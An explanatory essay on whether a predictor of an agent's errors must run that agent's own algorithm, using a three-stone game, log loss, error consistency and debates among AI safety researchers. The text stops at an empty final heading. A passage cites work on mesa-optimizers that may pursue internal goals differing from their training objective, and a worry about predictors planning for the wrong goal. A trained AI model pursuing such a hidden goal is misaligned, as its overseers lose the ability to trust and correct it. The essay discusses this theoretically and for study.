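# Must a predictor of an agent's mistakes run the agent's own algorithm?

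## Mistakes, error distributions and what it takes to predict them

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess player or a program that plans a delivery route. Real agents seldom choose perfectly, because working out the best action takes time, memory and knowledge that they lack. A chess player who looks only a few moves ahead, for example, will fall into traps that lie further ahead. An action is a *mistake* if it is worse, by the agent's own goal, than another action the agent could have taken, so a father who deliberately loses at chess to his daughter makes no mistake by losing.

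A *predictor* outputs probabilities for an agent's next action in a given situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin as roughly this kind of predictor. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first phase of their training, pretraining, as teaching them to predict what comes next in a document, given its beginning. People wrote many of those documents, and people make mistakes, so a good predictor of people also has to assign the right probabilities to mistakes. It could do this by working through the agent's own reasoning, but whether it could use a quite different method is disputed.

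### Where mistakes come from

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mistaken goals, mistaken plans and mistaken actions. Someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" may briefly have "paer" in mind, which is a mistaken goal. Plans go wrong because planning takes effort and the agent stops early, as when a person leaves the house without thinking far enough ahead to bring the keys. Dropping a block is a mistaken action.

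Their planning model builds on one by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. The agent searches possible futures until it has used up a limited budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again from where it ends up. The budget varies randomly between rounds of planning, and very long plans are unlikely. The search is also partly random, since the agent usually, but not always, explores the most promising-looking state next.

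An older and simpler approach, the noisy model, assumes that the agent knows the value of every action and picks better actions more often than worse ones, so its mistakes are slips in carrying out a correct plan. Alanqary and colleagues compared this model and the limited planner with the judgments of human observers, who watched an animated agent cross a maze towards one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one maze the agent uses a key on the first door to the red gem, has no key for the second, and gets stuck. When the agent opened the first door, the observers and the limited planner both inferred that it wanted the red gem. The noisy model lowered its probability for the red gem, because an agent that knew the value of every action would probably not have gone that way. Over all sixteen animations the limited planner's inferences correlated with the human ones at 0.87,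 the best of the models tested, although the simpler noise models did slightly better on plain slips of action. These results are stronger evidence about how people expect mistakes to arise than about how they do arise, since the researchers scripted the agents.

*Systematic* errors recur in the same kind of situation. For example, a short-sighted planner fails at every puzzle that needs a long plan. *Random* errors occur with no pattern from one occasion to the next. Many agents make both kinds, and a single mistake can have a systematic part and a random part.

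### The stone game

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ferguson, in *Game Theory*, solves the game by backward induction, starting from the end. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, any move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses to a competent opponent. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can win by leaving four. With eight left, every move leaves five, six or seven, so eight is also a losing position. The pattern repeats, so perfect play is to leave the opponent a multiple of four whenever possible. *NIM Games*, a handout based on notes by William Gasarch, gives the same rule.

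Now suppose an agent wants to win but does not know the rule. It looks three moves ahead: its own move, the opponent's reply, and its own next move. If a line of play ends within those moves, the agent knows who won. It gives all unfinished lines the same middling value. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, picks the move with the best resulting value, and breaks ties at random with equal chances.

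At a pile of 6 this works well. If the agent takes two stones, four are left, and whatever the opponent does, the agent can finish the pile on its next turn, within the three moves. If it takes three, the opponent will take the remaining three and win. If it takes one, five are left, and the opponent can then leave four, which is too many for the agent to clear in the last of the three moves, so that line is unfinished. The agent prefers a certain win to an unfinished line or a certain loss, so it takes two.

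At a pile of 9 the correct move is to take one and leave eight, but the win that follows is more than three moves away. Whichever move the agent considers, the opponent can prolong the game beyond the search depth, so all three moves get the same value and the agent picks one at random. Repeating this analysis for each pile from 1 to 12 gives the agent's whole pattern of play.

| Stones in the pile | Best move | Chance agent takes 1 | Chance agent takes 2 | Chance agent takes 3 | Chance of a mistake |
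|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | 1 | not possible | not possible | 0 |
| 2 | take 2 | 0 | 1 | not possible | 0 |
| 3 | take 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | every move loses | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | take 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | take 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | take 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | every move loses | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 9 | take 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | take 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
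| 11 | take 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 12 | every move loses | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The last column is zero at 4, 8 and 12 because every move there loses to best play, so the agent's random choice is never a mistake. The table has the same row for 4 and 8, although the agent plays at random for different reasons. At 4 its search finds three certain losses, and at 8 it finds three unfinished lines.

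An agent's *error distribution* gives, for every situation, the probability that the agent makes each possible mistake. The table shows this distribution for the stone-game agent. At 9, the mistakes are taking two and taking three, with probability 1/3 each. The distribution's systematic part is the list of piles at which the agent can go wrong, and its random part is the choice of move there. Ferguson's version starts with 21 chips, and the player who goes first can force a win. Going first against a perfect opponent, the agent would have to guess right four times in a row, with probability 1/3 each time, before reaching the piles it can handle, so it would win one game in 81.

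Simple noise would not produce this table. The searching agent never errs at a pile of 5 and errs two times in three at a pile of 9. A noisy player that knew which moves win and merely picked them more often would err equally often at both, because each pile offers one winning move and two losing ones.

### Scoring a predictor

The usual penalty for bad predictions when training a predictor is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is one bit if the predictor gave the actual move probability 1/2, and two bits if it gave 1/4. The penalty is zero if the predictor was certain and right, and infinite if it was certain and wrong.

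Suppose that at a pile of 9 a predictor gives probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ to the agent's taking one, two or three stones. Each move happens a third of the time, so the average cost is

−(1/3)(log₂ q₁ + log₂ q₂ + log₂ q₃).

This is smallest when the product q₁q₂q₃ is largest. Three numbers that sum to 1 have their largest product when they are equal, so the best prediction is 1/3 for each move, which averages log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Any other prediction gives a higher average. Assigning 1/2 to the winning move and 1/4 to each of the others averages 1.67 bits. Predicting that the agent will play like an expert, with 98% on the winning move and 1% on each of the others, averages about 4.4 bits. Knowing how to win the stone game therefore does not help predict this agent's move at 9.

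The same split between unavoidable and avoidable loss holds in general. For language models, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that the average loss equals the divergence between the true distribution and the model's distribution, which is zero only when the two agree, plus a constant that the model cannot affect. The constant is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the next item is even to someone who knows all the probabilities. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) describes it as the shortest average code length for the next token (a word or piece of a word) given what came before. At a pile of 9 the constant is the 1.58 bits, and at a pile of 6 it is zero because the agent's move is certain.

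So log loss rewards a predictor for reproducing the agent's mistakes at their true rates, not for correcting them. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the best possible pretrained language model matches its training distribution, and that models do repeat errors from their training data. They add that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, so training approaches a perfect predictor but does not reach it.

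*Calibration* is weaker than a full match, though the two are easy to confuse. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other figure. Training with log loss pushes models toward calibration because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, a model has not reached a minimum if scaling up its probabilities for some group of outcomes, and scaling down the rest, would lower the loss. They also reprint plots for OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

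A predictor can be calibrated overall, however, without matching the agent's error distribution in each situation. Suppose a predictor ignores the pile and always gives 1/3 to each move. If the twelve piles in the table come up equally often, the agent takes one, two and three stones a third of the time each, so this predictor is perfectly calibrated. But its log loss is 1.58 bits at every pile, while a predictor that has the whole table has that loss at only six piles and none at the others, an average of 0.79 bits.

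### Foreseeing one particular mistake

Predicting which random mistake an agent will make on a particular occasion is much harder than giving the right probabilities for its mistakes, and sometimes impossible. At a pile of 9, a predictor that assigns a probability of one third to each of the three moves has the distribution exactly right but cannot tell which move the agent will make next. If the agent breaks ties truly at random, no predictor can do better, however large it is or however well it models the agent. Even an exact copy of the agent's program would break its own ties and match the agent's move only a third of the time.

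The 1.58-bit floor depends on the agent's choices being truly random. Computers usually break ties with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure whose output only looks patternless. A predictor that had the procedure and its starting value could predict every move with zero loss. Whether the choices count as random therefore depends on what the predictor can observe and compute, and the floor holds for a predictor with no access to the source of the agent's choices.

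Human slips are harder to classify. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagines a person making up nonsense words and a mind that knows the person well enough to assign 20% probability to the next one, "mongo". The loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, against about 20 bits for a predictor that spread its probability evenly over a million candidate words. Yudkowsky does not suggest that existing models can do this, and his argument about how much ability it takes to predict human error is disputed. But the example illustrates how a choice can feel arbitrary to the person making it and still be partly predictable from outside.

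Some things cannot be predicted under any reasonable assumption about what the predictor can see. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays, a task that would produce errors "no matter how advanced the algorithm" because the photographs don't show the dates. But a birthday is fixed, so a model that has seen it often enough in training can memorise it. Kalai and colleagues accordingly tie the rate of such errors to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The agent's next coin toss at a pile of 9 can't be memorised, because it hasn't happened yet.

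### Does the table require the search?

With the random part set aside, the predictor still has to fill in the table with the right probability for every move from every pile. The agent's play comes from a search three moves deep. Does the predictor have to search three moves ahead as well, or could it get the same numbers another way, such as from a stored copy of the twelve rows?

The answer matters more for language models than for the stone game, because language models learn to predict people. Marks and colleagues hold that continuing human writing well requires modelling the writers' beliefs, intentions and desires. If predicting human mistakes accurately also required running human planning step by step, then training a model only to predict would put a working planner inside it, whether or not anyone wanted one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*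 (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve an internal goal, which may differ from the training objective.

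## When two systems count as equivalent

A predictor can be equivalent to an agent in several ways, and whether it has to search when the agent searches depends on which kind of equivalence it needs. The two may have equal accuracy, make mistakes on the same items, have the same error distribution, or run the same algorithm. Log loss rewards matching the error distribution, and the dispute is over whether a predictor can do that without running the agent's algorithm.

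### Four exact copies of the stone-game agent

The stone-game agent looks three moves ahead. Up to a pile of 7 it never errs, though at 4, where every move loses, it picks at random. From 8 upward it always picks at random. Four other procedures play the same way:

- The *one-move search* tries each legal move and looks at the pile that move leaves. It scores a pile of 0 or 4 as one and any other pile as zero, then takes the move with the best score and breaks ties at random.
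- The *remainder rule* divides the pile by four and takes the remainder. If the remainder is zero, or the pile is larger than 7, it picks at random.
- The *lookup table* stores the agent's move probabilities for piles 1 to 12, finds the row for the current pile and draws a move from it.
- The *capped expert* works out perfect play by backward induction, and picks at random if every move loses. If the pile is larger than 7, it discards its answer and picks at random anyway.

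With 6 stones in the pile, all four procedures take two. The one-move search does so because that leaves 4 stones, six divided by four leaves a remainder of two, the sixth row of the table gives taking two a probability of 1, and perfect play is to take two. With 4 stones, all four pick at random, because no move leaves 0 or 4 stones, the remainder is zero, the table gives each move a probability of 1/3, and every move loses. With 9 stones, all four also pick at random, the one-move search because the moves leave 8, 7 or 6 stones and it scores these equally. For piles of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, all four choose the same single move, as they do at 6, and for piles of 8, 10, 11 and 12 they all pick at random, as they do at 9.

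If each procedure's move probabilities are used to predict the agent's next move, all four reach the lowest possible log loss, an average of 0.79 bits over the twelve piles. But they do very different amounts of computation. For a pile of 9, the agent follows 27 lines of play, the one-move search looks at three piles, the remainder rule makes one comparison and the lookup table reads one row. The capped expert computes the winning move and then discards it. So a predictor that matches an agent's mistakes exactly may do much less planning than the agent, or may be capable of much better play.

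Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* over a set of situations if they give the same probabilities to the same actions in all of them. The agent and its four copies are behaviourally equivalent over piles 1 to 12. The lookup table has no row for 13, but the other three copies still match the agent there. A *surrogate* for a set of situations is a process that differs from the agent's algorithm but produces the same error distribution over that set. The agent in the stone game has many surrogates because the game is small and its pattern is simple, but a human being may not have one of manageable size.

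### Weak and strong equivalence

Psychologists ran into this problem when they began writing computer programs as theories of thinking, because a program can give the same answers as a person without working the same way. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, describes the distinction that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew in response. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The textbook's example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by fitting people's sentences into templates. Some people who talked to it were hard to convince that it wasn't human, although its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, never meant it to understand language.

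Two systems are *strongly equivalent* if they meet three conditions:

1. They produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
2. They do so by the same algorithm.
3. They run that algorithm on the same architecture, which means the same set of built-in basic operations.

The third condition matters because a step that is basic for one system may take several steps in another. One processor may have a built-in instruction for remainders, while another has to subtract the divisor repeatedly. Pylyshyn, in *Computation and cognition* (1980), argued that researchers have to validate the architecture and the algorithm independently, since a theorist who can adjust both after the fact has too much freedom to fit the observations. The terms are older than that paper, and Rosenberg and Mackintosh, in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1974), already discussed a version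 that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

Strong equivalence is too strict a standard for predictors. A brain and a neural network almost certainly have different basic operations, so the third condition would settle the question before anyone had looked at the algorithm. A more useful standard is *algorithmic fidelity*, which a predictor has if it reaches its output by the agent's own procedure, step for step, at a stated level of detail. (In survey research the phrase has another sense: *Out of One, Many* (2022) applies it to language models that reproduce the attitudes of particular groups of people.)

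### What mistakes give away

Different processes can give the same answers, but mistakes can rule a process out. Pylyshyn called this *error evidence*. The classic case is Conrad's 1964 analysis of which letters people confuse in short-term memory. If that memory held pictures of letters, people should mix up letters that look alike, such as E and F, and if it held sounds, letters that sound alike, such as B and V. Both theories could predict the same number of mistakes, but the confusions Conrad found fitted the sound theory. Baddeley later found the same with words, even when people had read them rather than heard them.

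As *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* recounts, Dawson and Harshman (1986) found that people mistook E for F, or E for L, more often than the reverse. They explained this with a model that recognises letters by collecting their strokes. Missing one of E's three horizontal strokes can turn it into an F, and missing two can turn it into an L, whereas mistaking an F for an E would mean detecting a stroke that is not there. A theory in which confusion depended only on how alike two letters look would predict equal rates in both directions, so the asymmetry counts against it.

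But a program that stored the measured confusion rates and drew its answers from them would show the same asymmetry without detecting any strokes, so error evidence can rule out some candidates but can't distinguish between those that remain.

Psychologists therefore also use evidence other than people's answers. Saul Sternberg asked people whether an item was on a list they had just memorised. If people check the whole list every time, each extra entry adds the same amount of time whether or not the item is there. If they stop at a match, each extra entry adds, on average, only half as much time when the item is there as when it isn't. Both methods give the same answers, but Sternberg's timings fitted a check of the whole list. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded a person thinking aloud while working on a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, and wrote a program with 14 rules that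 accounted for about 80% of the steps in the record.

Timing would also distinguish the stone-game agent from its copies. The agent searches two lines of play for a pile of 2 and 27 for a pile of 9, while the lookup table reads one row in either case. A predictor scored only on the agent's moves is not rewarded for reproducing the agent's timing or intermediate steps.

### Measuring shared mistakes

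Two systems with high accuracy agree on most items by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, which they call *error consistency*. It counts two systems as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they err independently, the share of items on which they agree should be

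c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means the two systems agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same items. Suppose two systems are each right on 80 items out of 100. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Each system makes 20 mistakes, and they share 10 of them, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

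Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks on altered photographs. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. They concluded that the networks probably use very different strategies from people. They consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy, because two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, always return the same list by different methods.

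Agents that err at random can run the same algorithm without making similar errors. Suppose two exact copies of the stone-game agent play every pile from 1 to 12 many times. Each is right 5/6 of the time, so chance agreement is 13/18. They actually agree 8/9 of the time, which gives a κ of 0.6. If they play only piles 9, 10 and 11, where all their mistakes occur, κ falls to 0.

A different algorithm can even have a higher κ with the agent than a copy does. A program that always makes a wrong move at 9, 10 and 11, and never errs elsewhere, has a κ of 0.75 with the agent, because it always gives the agent's more frequent result. It would be useless as a predictor, because it gives the winning moves at those positions zero probability, so its log loss would be infinite the first time the agent guessed right. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) likewise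 notes that a model can be more consistent with people than people are with each other.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved that, if two systems are equally accurate, κ equals the probability that one copies the other's result and otherwise answers independently. The 0.375 above corresponds to copying on three items in eight. They also found that, even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap that earlier work had reported between people and networks. When they reanalysed a benchmark of 52 networks, people were still more consistent with each other than the networks were with people, but every network's confidence interval overlapped its neighbours'. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of about 75%.

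If one system never errs, κ is zero whatever the other does, so a model's consistency with people must shrink towards zero as its accuracy nears 100%. κ also varies widely between pairs of people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives values from 0.150 to 0.812 for pairs among ten observers, with a mean of 0.489, so being "as consistent as two humans" is a loose standard. κ also ignores which wrong answer a system gives. For a predictor that outputs probabilities, log loss is the more direct test.

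### How much detail "the same algorithm" includes

If two systems can match in all their probabilities and still differ inside, it matters what counts as a difference. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) starts with Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The other version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. The subtracting version is slower, but a child who cannot yet divide could follow it. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

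Whether such differences matter depends on the purpose. A programmer short of computer memory may treat two programs as different algorithms that a mathematician interested in the underlying idea would consider the same. Small changes can also add up. Quicksort splits a list around a chosen element, which in some versions is the median of three elements. Using five instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but if the number keeps growing, the program eventually has to find the median of the whole list, which is nearly as hard as sorting it. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise equivalence relation captures "the same algorithm".

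A similar chain leads from the stone-game agent to its lookup table. The agent looks three moves ahead. A programmer can remove the third move by storing the fact that the agent wins if one, two or three stones remain on its turn. The resulting two-move search plays identically. The programmer can then remove the opponent's reply by storing that leaving 0 or 4 stones wins, leaving 1, 2 or 3 loses, and leaving more is unfinished. The resulting one-move search still plays identically. Storing the best moves themselves removes the remaining search. Each step replaces a little search with a little memory, and there is no obvious point at which the agent's algorithm disappears.

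Whether two systems run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. If the algorithm is "score each move and take the best", the three-move, two-move and one-move searches all run it, and the lookup table does not. If it also includes considering the opponent's replies, the one-move search no longer runs it. If it also includes looking at the agent's own next move, only the original three-move search runs it.

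### Lookup tables, rocks and untrained networks

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that works entirely by lookup table. It stores every sensible conversation up to some length and picks its replies from the store. Such a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by talking to both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Block's argument is that a machine can pass this test without coming close to genuine thought.

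Block's machine shows that it is logically possible for a predictor to match a person perfectly over all conversations of a given length without using any of the person's reasoning. But the machine would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and although almost all of them are nonsense, the sensible ones would still be far too many to store. The example therefore leaves open whether a predictor of feasible size would need that reasoning.

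Block's machine has the right behaviour without the right process. A definition that is too loose creates the opposite problem, because it lets any object count as running any process. Suppose a system runs a program whenever someone can pair its successive states with the program's. Someone could then pair the first temperature of a rock cooling in the shade with the first step of the stone-game agent's search, the second with the second, and so on, and the rock would count as playing the stone game. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1988 to show that such a definition makes running a program trivial.

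David Chalmers replied that the definition needs more structure. The program's state has several components, and the physical system must have corresponding parts that affect one another in the corresponding way. The correspondence must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock fails because it would have cooled the same way if the pile had held 9 stones instead of 6.

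In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this idea more exact. They treat an algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another, and ask whether changing a part of the system has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Researchers often test this by replacing part of a network's internal state with the state it would have had on a different input.

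The parts can be directions in the space of the neurons' joint activity rather than individual neurons. In one experiment that Geiger and colleagues describe, a network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs match. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. No groups of neurons corresponded to those intermediate results, but directions did once the researchers had rotated the space. On this account, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations between the two are allowed.

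Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any algorithm and any neural network that solve the same task, there is a translation under which the network implements the algorithm. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.

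The reason is easiest to see in the stone game. A network could work as a lookup table but keep a record of the pile throughout. A complicated translation could then read off the pile, carry out the three-move search itself, and label the result "the network's value for taking two", even though the network does no search.

Experiments supported this, even for networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. With flexible translations, language models with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly. Small trained models that had never learned the task also matched the algorithm, though less closely.

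Two results make this problem less serious. The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that the researchers had not used to fit the translation. Linear translations, which can rotate the space of activity but not bend it, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

### A test for "contains the agent's algorithm"

These results suggest a workable test. A researcher first writes down the agent's algorithm at a stated level of detail, as a set of intermediate quantities and the rules that connect them. The predictor contains the algorithm at that level if it meets four conditions:

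1. Parts of the predictor carry those quantities, and a simple translation, of a type the researcher chose in advance, can read them.
2. The translation also works in situations that the researcher did not use to find it.
3. Overwriting one quantity changes the later quantities and the output as the algorithm's rules require.
4. The same procedure finds no match in systems that lack the algorithm, such as an untrained network.

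The third condition separates the stone-game procedures even though their normal play is identical. At a pile of 6 the agent's search scores taking two as a certain win, taking one as unfinished and taking three as a certain loss. Suppose a researcher overwrites the score for taking two with "unfinished". The agent should now choose evenly between one and two. The nearest equivalent change in each copy has a different effect:

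| System | What the researcher overwrites | Chances of taking 1, 2, 3 at a pile of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-move agent | the score for taking two, from "win" to "unfinished" | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| One-move search | the score for leaving 4, from one to zero | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Capped expert | the label of a pile of 4, from "lost" to "won" for the player to move | 1, 0, 0 |
| Remainder rule | has no scores for moves | no equivalent |
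| Lookup table | has no scores for moves | no equivalent |

The capped expert switches to taking one because it labels piles from the smallest upward. Once it labels 4 as won for the player to move, it labels 5 as lost, so leaving 5 looks like the way to win.

Whether two systems count as equivalent still depends on the level of detail. The one-move search that stores three values and tells losing piles from unfinished ones would react to the change exactly as the agent does. It contains the agent's algorithm at the level of scoring moves and taking the best, but not at any level that includes the opponent's replies, because it has no scores for replies that a researcher could overwrite.

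The test needs access to the predictor's internals, because normal play is the same in every row of the table. Its result is usually a degree of match, such as the share of changes for which the predictor and the algorithm agree. Choosing a simple translation also takes judgement. Some small networks store information in non-linear ways, so a failure with linear translations is evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm is absent.

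A predictor can fail the test and still plan. The capped expert does not contain the agent's algorithm, but it works out perfect play at every pile, including those where it then plays at random.

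## The argument that predicting mistakes means running the agent's algorithm

The stone game has many surrogates because it is small and regular. Human beings are neither, and there is an argument that for a complicated agent the surrogates drop out and only the agent's own algorithm is left. Parts of it appear in several discussions of language models. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A predictor can work out an agent's right answers from the agent's goal, because many processes lead to the right answer.
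2. An agent's mistakes depend on the particular process the agent uses.
3. Over enough situations, the shortest description of the mistakes is that process.
4. Training finds short descriptions.
5. Therefore, a predictor that training has made accurate about the mistakes runs the agent's algorithm.

The idea is somewhat intuitive. A master and a beginner may both take two stones from a pile of 6, and the move reveals little about how either chose it. But a player who never errs up to a pile of 7 and then blunders at 9 has a particular limit, and it is natural to think that a predictor needs the same limit.

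Hubinger and colleagues raise the conclusion as a possibility when they discuss human modelling. They write that people often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization, and it could then reuse that machinery to optimize for itself. They add that predicting people might require "instantiating a process similar to human judgment, complete with internal motives". They also think this could happen in tasks that do not mention people, as long as people produced the training data. The passage doesn't distinguish between two possibilities. A predictor might contain a model of a human planner and consult it, or the predictor's own way of choosing might become human-like. If the numbered argument worked, it would show that the agent's algorithm is somewhere inside the predictor, but not which of these had happened.

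### Predicting from the goal alone

In an early forum discussion, AI safety researchers considered how a system could predict a person who is making plans. Physically simulating the person would take far too much computation. One suggestion was for the predictor to work out the person's goal, then use its own planning ability to find a good way of achieving it. Such a predictor would not need a copy of the person's reasoning, because two competent planners with the same goal often choose the same actions.

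In the stone game this works only some of the time. With 6 stones in the pile, a predictor that has the agent's goal can conclude that the agent will take two. With 4, every move loses, so the goal gives no reason to expect one move over another. Giving each move a probability of 1/3 is correct there only because this agent breaks ties evenly. With 9, the predictor would be certain the agent will take one stone, and would be wrong two times in three.

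Knowing the agent's goal is therefore enough to predict its action when there is a single best action and the agent finds it. The goal alone doesn't predict mistakes, because it doesn't determine how far ahead the agent looks. But the predictor can also estimate the agent's limits and restrict its own planning to match. The capped expert does this with one number, the pile size above which it discards its answer. So the failure of purely goal-based prediction doesn't show that a predictor has to plan the way the agent does.

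Working out the agent's goal is a separate difficulty. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A similar worry in the forum discussion was that a predictor might be very good at planning but only mediocre at telling what people are planning for. It could then do well in training and later produce plans that serve the wrong goal.

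The participants also disagreed about how much planning a predictor needs. One argued that a model far simpler than a whole brain can roughly predict most of what a person does, so a system doesn't need special planning faculties to predict planners, just as it doesn't need weather faculties to predict the weather. Another replied that this depends on how long the person thinks. Shallow pattern recognition might be enough to predict an answer that took a minute. If the person spends two weeks on a hard mathematical question, the predictor also has to decide which lines of thought are worth following, and by then its planning would be at least as competent as the person's. This is a good argument that predictors of careful thinkers will plan, but the predictors' intermediate steps need not resemble the thinkers' own.

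### Predicting an error and imitating one

The best-known exchange on this question took place in April 2023. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers train language models to predict human error, which is harder than imitating it. An outside mind that wants to predict a person's error has to know the person well enough to tell which error is coming, whereas the person simply makes it. If that mind were an actress playing the person, and she correctly guessed and performed the person's errors, it would not follow that she was as error-prone as her role.

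The actress is a good counterexample to the claim that a predictor of mistakes must share the weakness that causes them. The capped expert is a smaller example of the same kind, since it can play perfectly and errs only because its role requires it.

Yudkowsky's other main example uses hash functions, which turn a text into a short scrambled code. The code is easy to compute from the text, but with a well-designed function it is practically impossible to recover the text from the code. In the example, a web page lists codes, each followed by the text it came from. The person who wrote the page only had to choose each text and run the function. A predictor that reads from left to right sees the code first, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the text.

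This example supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting can be harder than generating, but also counts against the numbered argument. The writer's algorithm (choose a text, then hash it) easily produces such pages, but a predictor that merely ran it would almost never choose the right text, because the writer knew something the predictor cannot see. The stone game has no such gap in knowledge, since the agent and the predictor see the same pile, but written text often has one. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on the post, gave the example of chess records that name the winner before they list the moves. Someone predicting those moves should use the result, which the players could not know.

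Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking the way people do. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, called this reasoning wrong, arguing that real predictors have limited resources. Kulveit asks how a bounded system would use its computation, and says that predicting a person's every error would often waste it. In Kulveit's view, the simplest way to predict systematic errors would often be "to emulate the process which led to the error", while predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers.

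This remark is the closest anyone in the exchange comes to claiming that the agent's process is the shortest description of its mistakes, but it is more careful. Kulveit wrote "often", and added that differences in architecture and resources can lead a model either to think as a person would or to predict people in a highly non-human way. The three-move search is a simple way to generate the systematic part of the stone-game agent's errors, which is the list of piles where the agent can go wrong, but it may not be the simplest way.

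Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT models are predictors and would probably think in ways very unlike people. But Christiano doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about actual models. In a game of rock paper scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A trained player that wins a third of its games has not broken it, and it would be odd to call its task hard. Likewise, the existence of unpredictable hashes on the internet does not show that any model has learned to reverse them.

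Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write, or *by* predicting it. To test this, he proposed asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict the text of a person reasoning step by step about what will happen. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thought each method would be better in some respects.

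If a model does reason by predicting people, it has something like algorithmic fidelity at the level of the steps people write down. This counts as running the agent's algorithm, but only coarsely, because people don't write down most of what happens between one sentence and the next. Christiano himself thought that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" was probably a bad description of what GPT does. The comparison is also harder to interpret now because, according to Levine, newer models can increasingly reason without writing any steps.

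### The shortest description of the mistakes

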